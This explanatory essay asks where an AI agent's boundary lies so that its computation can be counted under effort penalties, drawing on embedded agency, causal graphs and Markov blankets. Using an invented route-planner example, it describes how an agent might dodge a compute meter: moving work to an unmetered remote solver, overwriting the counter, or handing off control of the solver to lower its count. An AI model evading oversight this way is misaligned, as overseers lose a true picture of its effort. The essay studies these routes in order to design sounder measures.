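# Where an AI agent ends: drawing a boundary in order to count its computation

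## Why computation cannot be attributed to an agent before its boundary is drawn

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Deciding how to act takes computation, which we can count in operations, the elementary steps of a computer, such as adding or comparing two numbers. Some proposals for making powerful agents safer rely on this count to limit the computation an agent may use on a task, or to penalize the agent for using it. But to count an agent's computation, we must first draw a boundary between the agent and its environment, which determines which computations are the agent's own. Nobody supplies this boundary in advance for a program that runs on ordinary hardware, inside the world it acts on, and that can call on other programs and people.

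### Charging an agent for its thinking

The practical need to count an agent's computation comes from a worry about agents that pursue a goal too hard. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a system instructed to make 1,000 paperclips. It makes them, then uses every resource it can reach to become more certain that it made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults. Its owners would have preferred a system that did "not try so hard". A modest target does not by itself produce mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme solution. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A plan that works with probability 0.9999 still beats one that works with probability 0.999, so the agent always has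 a reason to keep raising the probability. If the agent instead accepts any plan with a probability above 0.95, a mild plan passes, but so does an extreme one, which may be the first the agent thinks of.

An effort penalty is a term in the agent's objective that penalizes the computation attributed to the agent. In the simplest version, the agent maximizes V − λC, where V is the value of the result, C is the number of operations and λ is the penalty per operation. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, explains why such a penalty should make the agent search less, using a machine that sells tickets. Each ticket costs c and carries a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player can stop at any time and cash in the best ticket so far. If that ticket shows x, another ticket beats it with probability 1 − x, by an average of (1 − x)/2,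 so the expected gain from buying one more is (1 − x)²/2. The player should stop once this gain is no larger than c, which happens when x reaches 1 − √(2c). If tickets cost 0.02, the player stops on reaching at least 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. If they cost 0.0002, the player holds out for at least 0.98, which takes about fifty, and if they are free, the player never stops.

For an agent, candidate plans replace the tickets, and the computation needed to find and evaluate a plan replaces the ticket price. An agent that still maximizes its expected payoff will accept the first plan above some threshold, and the threshold falls as the computation needed per plan rises. Kinniment presents this as a direction for research and does not really expect a straightforward version to keep real agents mild, partly because an agent can do very well under a badly specified penalty by finding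 a way around it.

Developers already use penalties of this kind when they train language models, mostly to save money. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and the length of that working in tokens (words or pieces of words) is a rough measure of effort. Under the reward rule in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer receives 1 minus a small penalty per token, and a wrong answer receives nothing. Naively combining reward and penalty in this way often makes the model worse at its task. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the penalty, making it larger for extra tokens on problems the model usually solves than on hard ones.

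Even a token count depends on which tokens are included. Some models reason in a hidden channel and return only a short answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, recorded the hidden tokens. Several models with a reputation for reasoning returned none under a plain call, while a few others returned many thousands. A model that returns no hidden tokens may still have reasoned, since it can write out its steps in its visible output. A count of hidden tokens would miss those steps. A count of all tokens would include them but miss a program that the model starts on another computer, because that program's operations are not tokens of the model. Taylor and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem in 2016. They wrote that it was not yet clear how to measure optimization, and they hoped for systems with no incentive to "outsource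 computation to the physical world".

The C in V − λC is therefore incomplete until someone says whose operations it covers.

### The textbook agent and the embedded agent

Most of the theory of rational action does not address where an agent ends. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats the definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which says an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, turns this definition into a loop in which the agent sends out an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses again. The definition already sets the boundary, so the agent's computation is whatever happens between receiving an observation and sending out an action.

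*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the loop with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is not in the game, so he never has to think about himself. The paper's formal counterpart to Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with short descriptions, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment may contain a second AIXI, the true environment is outside the class the first one considers, and guarantees that assume it is inside no longer apply.

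Emmy, the other character in *Embedded Agency*, is an embedded agent, meaning her thinking is a physical process inside the world she is trying to change. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them.

An AI agent has no clear physical edge because it shares hardware with other programs and has no distinct input and output channels. For example, a planning program on an office computer shares memory chips with the operating system, and one processor switches between the two many times a second. The disk holds a file that the program wrote yesterday and will read tomorrow. Fetching an intermediate result from memory differs from fetching one over a network cable mainly in distance and speed. We could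 call the network connection the program's output channel, but we could also draw the boundary around the running process, the processor, the metal case or the whole building, since nothing in the hardware determines which is right.

A simulated agent usually has a clearer boundary, because its programmer writes the agent and its world as separate pieces of code. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) observes that the algorithm selecting such an agent's policy is typically insulated from the simulated world, whereas an embodied agent's sensors, policy and actuators are all part of the environment's state. No programmer has set the boundary of a physical agent, and Demski and Garrabrant encounter this problem when they discuss copies. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, their example agent, Emmy, may think she controls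 one robot or both, depending on how she draws the boundary around herself. That choice would also double or halve a count of her computation.

### An agent computed by its own environment

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of Emmy's situation. The environment is a computer that can run any algorithm, and every part of it follows the same local rule. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so an agent could exist there as a patch of cells, and the grid's ordinary rule would perform all of the agent's computation.

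To describe the agent, one chooses some cells as its inputs, some as its outputs and some as its internal state. Every patch of cells also has what Lewandowski and colleagues call a boundary-space, which is the set of outside cells that one must know, along with the patch itself, to work out the patch's future state. For a single cell, the boundary-space is its eight neighbours when looking one step ahead, and the other 24 cells of the surrounding five-by-five block when looking two steps ahead.

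Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the boundary-space of an agent's internal cells coincides with its input cells for some number of steps ahead, the agent's patch of the grid is equivalent to a policy with a memory, and the rest of the grid is equivalent to an environment that the policy partially observes. This is the standard agent-environment loop, so an embedded agent can have a clear boundary. However, the theorem only tests a set of internal cells that someone has already chosen, and the same definitions provide a boundary-space for every finite set of cells, including half of the agent, or the agent plus some empty grid next to it. They also prove that the agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state, so redrawing the patch to include more cells raises the limit although nothing on the grid has changed. Their own project, a theory of agents that must keep learning,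 can simply stipulate the patch, but counting an agent's computation requires a reason for choosing that patch.

One alternative to drawing a boundary is to treat the agent as part of the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a step in that direction. They call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", and they analysed a variant that predicts its own actions and observations together, as a single stream from a single source. They considered a very easy environment, where each observation is just the previous action. For some sequences of actions, the variant's predictions never settle on the right answer.

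The result is narrow. No computer program could generate those sequences, it is unknown whether the variant's own choices would ever produce one, and a standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes the failure in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter's remark on an older, more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring matters more for counting computation. In that model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. It would not help with counting the agent's computation either, because nothing on the tape marks which steps are the agent's.

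### The route planner

In an invented example, a program called the route planner plans deliveries for a haulage firm. A compute meter on its machine counts the operations it uses there, and its objective includes an effort penalty based on that count. The planner can work out tomorrow's route alone, using 10^15 operations. It can also use 10^12 operations to write a careful request to a remote solver, which then uses 10^15 operations on a machine the meter does not cover and returns an equally good route. The planner keeps a notes file with results from earlier days, and it may send questions to a human operator who knows the roads.

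Suppose it calls the solver. How much computation did the planner use?

The meter shows 10^12 operations. If the solver's operations count as the planner's, the total is 10^15 + 10^12, about a thousand times as much. That total is also slightly more than the planner would have needed alone, so a penalty on the meter's reading favours the option that uses more computation overall. The notes file performs no operations, but a large search last week may be why finding today's route takes so few. There is no agreed way to convert the operator's ten minutes of thought into operations.

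Neither of the two simplest rules for counting the planner's computation works. If we count only the metered machine, the planner can keep most of the computation out of the count by sending a message. If we count everything the planner sets in motion, the total includes the drivers' navigation devices, the operator's second thoughts and much of what the firm does next week. Kinniment describes the same problem, that it seems very hard to hold an agent responsible for the thinking of its delegates and successors without also holding it responsible for the resources behind all future human thinking. A fixed boundary around one machine also fails to meet a requirement in the wiki entry on mild optimization, that an agent should not pass as mild if it builds a second AI that optimizes hard, however little effort the building took.

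Penalizing elapsed time instead of operations would limit delay without measuring how much search the solver does. The penalty needs no boundary, because time passes at the same rate whoever does the computing, and it may well be a useful restraint. But the solver could perform 10^12 operations in an hour or 10^20, depending on its hardware, and the penalty would be the same.

### Variables, graphs and interventions

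Improving on the two simple rules requires a precise way to express which parts of a system depend on which. A variable is a quantity that can take different values, such as the state of a bridge (open or closed) or the contents of the notes file. A probability distribution gives each possible value a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a bridge on tomorrow's route is closed with probability 0.2. The operator sends the planner a message about whether the bridge is open or closed, and the message is right nine times in ten in either case. The planner avoids the bridge exactly when the message reports a closure.

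In this small system, the route depends on whether the bridge is open. The planner avoids the bridge with probability 0.9 if it is closed and 0.1 if it is open. But once the message is known, also knowing the state of the bridge doesn't help predict the route. The state of the bridge, A, and the route, B, are therefore conditionally independent given the message, C, which means that P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C) for every value of C that can occur. The vertical bar means "given".

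In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences, here bridge → message → route. The bridge is a parent of the message, and the route is the message's child. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard formal version, in which a function sets each variable from its parents and some random noise. An intervention sets a variable from outside to see which others change. For example, do(message = closed) replaces the function that normally sets the message with the fixed value "closed" and leaves every other function as it was.

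Seeing a value and setting it have different consequences. Someone who sees a message reporting a closure should raise the probability that the bridge is closed from 0.2 to about 0.69 (0.18 divided by 0.26), but someone who forges the message should leave it at 0.2, because forging a message closes no bridges. The route changes either way. Conditional independence alone would not reveal this difference, because a graph with both arrows reversed, route → message → bridge, implies the same independence. The same problem arises with the route planner and its solver. Records may show that the solver's machine is busy whenever the planner is waiting, but an experiment that blocks the planner's requests would be needed to settle which of them set the other to work.

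### Two ways to get a low reading

The meter can show 10^12 operations for two reasons. In the case above, the planner used 10^12 operations on the metered machine and the solver did the rest elsewhere. This is a boundary shift, in which the agent causes computation to happen where the meter does not count it, while the meter still reads correctly. Alternatively, the planner could perform all 10^15 operations on its own machine and then overwrite the counter with 10^12. This is meter tampering, in which the agent makes the reading differ from the computation the meter is supposed to measure. In a causal graph with an arrow from the machine's operations to the reading, tampering interferes with that arrow, while a boundary shift leaves it intact and moves the operations to another machine.

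Tampering and boundary shifts also need different remedies. Making the counter impossible to overwrite prevents forgery, while counting the solver's computation requires a boundary that includes it, and neither fix solves the other problem. Taylor and colleagues discuss a close relative of tampering, in which a system that should put a sandwich in a room shows the camera a printed picture of one and puts a rock of the right weight on the scale. They first suggest building sensors that are harder to fool, though they doubt this will hold up against highly capable systems. Better sensors would not fix a boundary shift, because the meter already measures its own machine correctly and the open question is what else it should cover.

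There are three formal accounts of where to draw the boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent, as the message does for the route and the bridge. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and the resulting world in each cell. Each such table is one way of dividing the world into agent and environment. Kenton and colleagues give a causal account that identifies agents by intervention, in which a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

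## Settling the purpose, the variables and the tests before drawing the line

Before applying one of these accounts, an analyst has to decide what the boundary is for, which variables will describe the system, and how much time the description covers. Different decisions lead to different boundaries, and so to different counts.

### What the count is for

When the route planner calls the remote solver and asks the operator a question, how much of the resulting work counts as the planner's depends on who wants to know.

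Someone who wants to limit search needs a boundary around all the searching that serves the planner's goal, wherever it happens, including the solver's operations. The boundary can exclude the operating system on the metered machine, because it would do much the same work whatever route the planner was looking for.

Billing follows who owns the hardware. The haulage firm pays for everything that runs on its machine, including the operating system, and the solver's owner pays for the solver. Boundaries drawn for billing can't overlap, because two owners would then pay for the same operation. Boundaries drawn to limit search can overlap, so if the planner and the solver both have effort penalties, the solver's 10^15 operations can reasonably count against both.

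Suppose the route sends a lorry over a bridge that is too weak for it. An investigator assigning responsibility wants to know who could have prevented this. If the operator knew about the bridge and approved the route anyway, the boundary should include the operator, even though the operator performed no countable operations. It should probably exclude the solver, which did nearly all the computing but had no information about the lorry's weight.

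A buyer comparing the planner with a rival product needs to use the same boundary for both, one that includes everything either product uses to produce a route. Otherwise, whichever product sends more of its work outside the boundary will look more efficient.

Even the designers of a single system may want to draw several boundaries around the same agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the agent as a unit of system design with its own lifecycle, budget, authority and oversight. For example, the planner's budget could cover the solver's operations even if the planner's authority extends only to sending the solver a request.

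### Variables and timescale

A description with one variable per machine can show that the solver's machine responds to the planner's, but it cannot separate the planner from the operating system on the same processor. If a description includes the solver's answer but not its activity, it leaves out the 10^15 operations, and no method applied to that description will find them.

The timescale matters because the planner can reuse results saved in its notes file. Suppose it uses 7 × 10^15 operations for a search on Sunday, saves the results, and then needs only 10^12 operations on each of the next six days. A count for Tuesday alone would be about a thousandth of the week's daily average, which is slightly more than 10^15 operations.

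A short observation window can also hide who started something. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) compares a person who dives off a cliff with one who falls. Gravity and air resistance dominate both drops, and the physical difference between them is tiny. The diver's action lies mainly in the muscle movements before the jump. Similarly, a record that began just after the planner sent its request would show an idle program and a busy solver.

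### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency depends on prior choices like these, which it calls a reference frame. The paper uses four conditions for agency, largely taken from Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms, and it adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Barandiaran and colleagues list three conditions because they treat the last two as one. Abel and colleagues argue that we cannot check any of the four without first making a choice of this kind.

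Where the boundary falls can depend on the activity. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person for some activities but not for others.

We need a causal model to decide whether a system is the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. But whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller included, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

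Any behaviour fits some goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C perfectly achieves the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. More generally, a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. We therefore need an extra principle to say that a system meaningfully has a goal, such as a preference for simple goals or a requirement that the goal help explain what the system does.

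Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. For example, a program may use a fixed rule to assign an action to each observation. It adapts if we count changes in its actions, which vary with its observations, but not if we count only changes in its rule.

Of the four conditions, the boundary matters most for counting operations, because it determines whose operations to include. The other three mainly affect whether the solver or the operator is an agent in its own right, which an investigator might care about more than an engineer would. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they offer neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof. But they can cite mathematics to support the claim that moving a boundary has real consequences.

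### What changes when the boundary moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) discusses programs that learn to play video games from the screen. Programmers commonly shrink the image before the learning program receives it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, which then sends out small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones, without changing what the machine does.

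But reinforcement learning theory gives different answers in the two cases. A central quantity, Q*, is the expected total reward from taking a particular action in a particular state and acting as well as possible afterwards. In Jiang's simplest example, there are two equally likely states and no choice of action. One state gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and a preprocessing step makes them look identical. If that step belongs to the agent, Q* is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. If it belongs to the environment, there is only one state, and Q* is 0.5.

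The choice of boundary also changes what can be guaranteed. With unlimited data that cover every case, a standard theorem guarantees a learner at least the best achievable reward minus twice the square root of its mean squared prediction error. A learner that cannot tell the two states apart predicts 0.5 in both. If the preprocessing belongs to the agent, the mean squared error is 0.25 and the guaranteed reward is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is useless because rewards are never negative. If the preprocessing belongs to the environment, the error is zero and the guaranteed reward is 0.5, which is what the learner gets.

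The best policy can change too, as in another of Jiang's constructions, illustrated here with invented numbers. A robot turns left or right and then enters room A or room B. It enters room A with probability 0.9 if it turns left and 0.6 if it turns right. In room A, pressing button A gives a reward of 1 and pressing button B gives none, while in room B the rewards are reversed. A filter on the camera makes the rooms look the same to the program that chooses the robot's actions.

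| | Filter belongs to the environment | Filter belongs to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | The same image in both rooms | A different image in each room |
| Best policy | Turn left, then press button A | Turn either way, then press the matching button |
| Expected reward of the best policy | 0.9 | 1 |
| Expected reward of always turning left and pressing A | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the filter inside the agent, turning left gives the best policy no advantage. Jiang points out that demonstrations from such a policy could be useless to a learner that receives only the filtered images, because the turn is the decision that matters for that learner.

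Jiang lists Q* and other value functions, the best policy and its value, and Bellman errors among the quantities that depend on the boundary. Bellman errors measure how far a value estimate differs from the reward and the next step's estimate combined. The expected return of a fixed policy from fixed starting conditions does not depend on the boundary, as the last row of the table shows. Some learning algorithms also behave the same wherever we draw the boundary. For one of them, fitted Q-iteration, Jiang proves a performance guarantee whose assumptions do not depend on the boundary.

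That suggests using only quantities that don't depend on where we draw the line. The total number of operations on all machines is the obvious one for computation, but penalizing it brings back the unworkable rule of counting everything. A penalty on the planner's own computation does depend on the line. It favours calling the solver if the line surrounds only the metered machine, and working alone if the line surrounds both machines, even though the physical events are the same wherever we draw it.

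Records of normal operation may not be enough to measure a boundary-dependent quantity either. Jiang considers data in which every input appears once with a label of 0 or 1. The labels could be coin flips, or a hidden rule could determine each one from its input. No algorithm can reliably tell which, because that would require seeing the same input more than once. Someone who can reset the system to an earlier state and run it again can find out, but they have to decide what to restore. In a simulated game of chance, restoring the random number generator along with everything else makes the outcome fully predictable.

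### Whether a relative boundary is an arbitrary one

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, and this is the weakest part of their case. Velocity is relative to a frame too. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is a matter of opinion, and adding the train's speed converts the first into the second. There can also be good reasons to choose a particular frame. Speed limits use the road's frame because the people a car might hit are standing beside the road.

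Operation counts are just as easy to convert. If a log records each component's operations, extending the boundary from the metered machine to include the solver means adding 10^15. The log doesn't determine which total to penalize, but the purpose often does. A limit on search, for example, has to include the solver. The comparison with velocity is imperfect, though, because "search that serves the planner's goal" is much less precise than "relative to the road". It leaves open whether and how to count the operator, or a search last week that served several goals.

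*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defends a similar position. Its definition of an agent depends on a level of description, a time horizon and a policy for keeping the system going. It denies that this makes agency an arbitrary observer effect, and it compares systems only when these choices match.

Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, develop a formal version of this idea for groups. They count a group as one agent when a simple model with one agent faithfully captures the causal behaviour of a more detailed model of the group. One of their examples is an actor-critic system, a learning program with two parts. The actor chooses actions to maximize the reward that the critic predicts, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the actual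 reward. Neither part maximizes the actual reward, but the pair behaves like a single agent that does.

They also deal with the thermostat problem. Anything counts as an agent if we let it have a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, but we can't predict anything from such a goal. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour would differ between at least two settings of the rules governing the rest of the system. This test eliminates many empty descriptions, but it can leave more than one good one. The actor and the critic are still two agents in the detailed model, and the planner and its solver might likewise pass whether we describe them as two agents or as one.

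Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the whole approach because they hold that a genuine agent defines its own boundary. If an agent needed an observer to separate it from its environment, then the observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on. Their objective criterion defines a system as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the network. A bacterium qualifies because its chemical reactions build the membrane that keeps those reactions together. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, and Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call robots agents for similar reasons.

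This criterion does not help much with the route planner. The planner depends on electricity and maintenance, which the firm pays for with money from deliveries, so the smallest network that qualifies may be the entire firm. The regress argument is also unconvincing when the aim is to meter a program, because an engineer with a purpose already exists and can draw the line without explaining what makes engineers agents. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) continues the search for an account of agency that does not rely on an outside modeller, but it addresses how a system initiates an action and sets aside how it might determine its own boundary.

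There seems to be no direct published rebuttal of Abel and colleagues. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, uses their language to describe one agent acting among others that learn. While the others keep their policies fixed, we can treat them as part of the agent's environment without changing its expected results. When they update, the agent faces a different environment, and Malenfant says that the boundary moves. In the mathematics, however, the environment's behaviour changes while the list of what belongs to the agent stays the same. If the route planner's solver retrained every night, a description of it as a fixed tool would be accurate for a day but might be wrong by the end of the week.

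### Three tests for a boundary

Once we have fixed the purpose, the variables and the timescale, we can put three questions to any account of where an agent ends.

One test is whether an account of an agent's boundary singles out one boundary. The definition of boundary-space by Lewandowski and colleagues does not, because every finite patch of cells has a boundary-space. For Markov blankets, the answer depends partly on an unresolved dispute about whether they are real features of a system or the modeller's choices.

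An agent's behaviour at its boundary does not determine how many operations happen inside. For example, two planners could return the same route for every request, even though one runs a search that takes 10^15 operations each time and the other looks up the answer in a huge table using a million. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately base their account only on behaviour, so it cannot distinguish the two planners.

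One test of an account is whether its answer holds up when the agent acts to change it. A common rule in reinforcement learning assigns to the environment anything the agent cannot change at will. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings. An agent with an effort penalty has a reason to shift the boundary so that less of its computation is counted. If the count covers only the machines that the planner controls, the planner can hand control of the solver to a small scheduling script. The computation attributed to the planner then falls by 10^15 operations, although the solver searches as before. To pass this test, an account must leave the agent no way to lower its count without also reducing the search.

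## Drawing the boundary with Markov blankets

We can draw a system's boundary along a known set of variables if everything that passes between the system and its surroundings goes through them. The operator's message separates the route from the bridge in this way. In 1988, the computer scientist Judea Pearl described such separating sets in general and called them Markov blankets. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used them to mark the edges of living things, and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch adapted the idea to measure how much a boundary leaks.

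### Pearl's blanket

The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables whose values, once known, make the variable independent of all the others. In a causal graph, this set consists of the variable's parents, its children, and its children's other parents.

The children's other parents belong in the blanket because, once we know an effect, learning about one cause can change the probability of another. Suppose a lorry arrives late if its route is long or the traffic is heavy, and these are independent, each with probability 1/2. If we learn that the lorry was late, the probability of a long route rises to 2/3. If we then learn that the traffic was light, the route must have been long, and if we learn that it was heavy, the probability falls back to 1/2. The traffic helps us guess the route only once we know whether the lorry was late. The blanket of the route therefore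 contains the operator's message, the lorry's lateness and the traffic, and the bridge lies outside it.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) traces how the Markov blanket, a tool for statistical inference, came to describe the boundary between an agent and its environment. Markov blankets were originally used to reduce the computation needed for inference. In an example from the paper, a network has 18 hidden variables and two observed ones. A standard method of estimating one hidden variable would average over the other 17, but that variable's blanket contains only six, so the rest can be ignored. The hidden variable next to it has a different blanket. Pearl's definition provides a blanket for any variable or group of variables, but we have to specify the variable or group first.

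### Friston's four groups of states

Friston's free energy principle holds that a system which stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were reducing an upper limit on how surprising its sensory states are under a model of what causes them. Applying the principle requires separating the system from its surroundings, so Friston sorts all states into four groups. Internal states are inside the system and external states are outside it. The outside affects the inside through sensory states, and the inside affects the outside through active states. Together, the sensory and active states form the Markov blanket between the two.

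The contents of the route planner's working memory could be its internal states. Incoming messages from the operator and the solver would be sensory states, and outgoing requests and finished routes would be active states. The bridge, the operator and the solver's machine would be external.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write the division as three equations, where s stands for the external states, b for the blanket and z for the internal states:

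ds/dt = f(s, b) + noise

db/dt = g(s, b, z) + noise

dz/dt = h(b, z) + noise

The internal states do not appear in the first equation and the external states do not appear in the third, so neither group affects the other directly.

The independence that follows from these equations holds given the blanket's full history, but not always given its current state alone. Suppose the operator reported yesterday that the bridge was closed, the planner kept this report in its memory, and today's only message is about fuel prices. Someone who knows only today's message could still learn about the bridge by reading the planner's memory. If they know every message so far, and messages are the planner's only source of information, they learn nothing more about the bridge from its memory. An engineer who wants to use the planner's ports as its blanket therefore needs a complete log of what has passed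 through them.

In 2013, Friston tried to show a blanket forming by itself in a simulated "primordial soup". Particles drifted through a thick fluid and exerted short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces on one another, except that a third of them could not affect the others electrochemically. At the end of the simulation, Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically and took the eight most densely connected ones as the internal states. The blanket consisted of their parents, their children and their children's other parents. In a picture of the result, the blanket particles surround the internal ones much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

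The picture is less surprising than it looks because the forces act only over short distances, so the particles that affect the central eight must be close to them. Bruineberg and colleagues also point out that Friston gives no reason for leaving the Newtonian forces out of the graph, and that he fixed the number of internal particles in advance. Choosing a different number would have moved the membrane.

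### Measuring how much a boundary leaks

Most real boundaries are imperfect. For example, a program on a shared computer may read memory that another program has written, without any message passing through its input port. Critch's version allows for this by measuring how far a boundary falls short of a perfect blanket.

Critch divides the state of the world at time t into four parts that together describe it completely. V is the inside of the system, A is the part of its boundary that the inside mainly controls (its actions), P is the part that the environment mainly controls (its perceptions), and E is the environment. The parts need not be distinct regions of space, although Garrabrant prefers to keep "boundary" for dividing physical space and to use "frame" for dividing the world by its features.

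The measures use mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(X; Y | Z) is the reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y, for someone who already knows Z. Critch's two measures are:

Infiltration = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

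Agg combines the values for all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration is how much the present environment helps predict the system's next inside state and action once we know its present inside state, action and perception. Exfiltration is how much the present inside state helps predict the next perception and environment once we know the present action, perception and environment. If both are zero, all influence between the inside and the environment passes through the perceptions and actions.

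Suppose the environment holds a fair coin, independent of the planner's current inside, action and perception. If everything enters through the input port, the coin can affect the port at the next step but can't affect the planner's memory until the step after that. By then we already know the port's contents, so infiltration is 0.

Now suppose that, at every step, shared memory also writes one bit into the planner's memory. Half the time this bit is a copy of the coin, and half the time it is random noise, with nothing to show which. The bit matches the coin with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Our uncertainty about the bit is 1 bit before we know the coin's value, and knowing it reduces that uncertainty to −(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4), or about 0.81 bits. Infiltration is the difference, about 0.19 bits a step. If shared memory always copies the coin, knowing the coin's value removes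 all uncertainty about the bit, and infiltration is 1 bit a step.

Small changes to the example can change these numbers. If the planner's memory also records whether each bit is a copy or noise, copying half the time gives 0.5 bits instead of 0.19, because the coin then fully determines the bit in half of the cases. If the shared memory copies the coin every tenth step and writes nothing in between, infiltration averages 0.1 bits and has a maximum of 1 bit.

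Infiltration also depends on the coin. If the coin lands heads 99 times in 100, constant copying gives only about 0.08 bits, and if it has two heads, infiltration is 0, even though the wiring is the same. So a low reading can mean that the boundary is sound or that little was happening outside it during the test.

Critch developed these measures to describe living systems, which make decisions that keep their own boundaries intact. Critch's decision rule takes the current states of the inside, action and perception and gives probabilities for the next states of the inside and action. The environment is not an input, so the rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero.

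Garrabrant doubts that every part of a boundary is clearly an action or a perception, since the inside and the environment may both control it, or neither may. Critch suggests settling such cases with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint causes. The planner's notes file is such a case if the operator also edits it directly. If we treat the file as part of the planner's inside or as an action, the operator's edits count as infiltration. If we treat it as a perception or as part of the environment, the planner's own entries count as exfiltration. Shapley values could tell us how to classify the file, but every classification leaves either infiltration or exfiltration. To remove both, we would have to change the system, for example by making the operator submit edits through the input port.

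### Agents that move

The researcher Sam Eisenstat has a more basic objection, which Demski published. A blanket in Pearl's sense is a fixed set of variables in a graph, and in a physical model each variable describes one place at one time. If an agent stays still or follows a predictable path, we can pick out the variables along that path, but most agents move in response to what they meet.

Programs do this as well. Suppose the operating system keeps the planner's working memory in block 1 when the machine is quiet and moves it to block 2 when the machine is busy. A boundary around block 1 excludes the planner whenever the machine is busy. One around both blocks always contains the planner, but it also contains any other program using the spare block, so no fixed set of blocks contains all of the planner and nothing else.

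Looking up which block the planner is using doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone learns the values of its variables. Once we know all the values, every variable is trivially independent of the others. We could build a different graph, with one variable for the planner's state wherever it is, but whoever builds that graph has already found the planner and doesn't need a blanket to locate it.

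The researcher John Wentworth replied that the objection uses too narrow a notion of a blanket. A blanket could be any quantity calculated from the underlying variables, such as "the contents of whichever ports the planner is using now", which stays well defined while the planner moves. Wentworth also thought that a version of the objection still holds, because if we don't know where an agent will be, we presumably don't know which quantity to calculate. The simplest setup would then lack some account of where the agent is.

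Demski was not convinced by that last step. We can know that the temperature and lighting at an animal's skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. But Demski accepted Wentworth's main point and added a note to the post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal graph.

This is only a partial retraction, because without the graph we may lose the direction of influence. Critch needs influence to run inward through perceptions and outward through actions, but a quantity calculated from variables scattered across a machine may separate the inside from the outside statistically without having any such direction.

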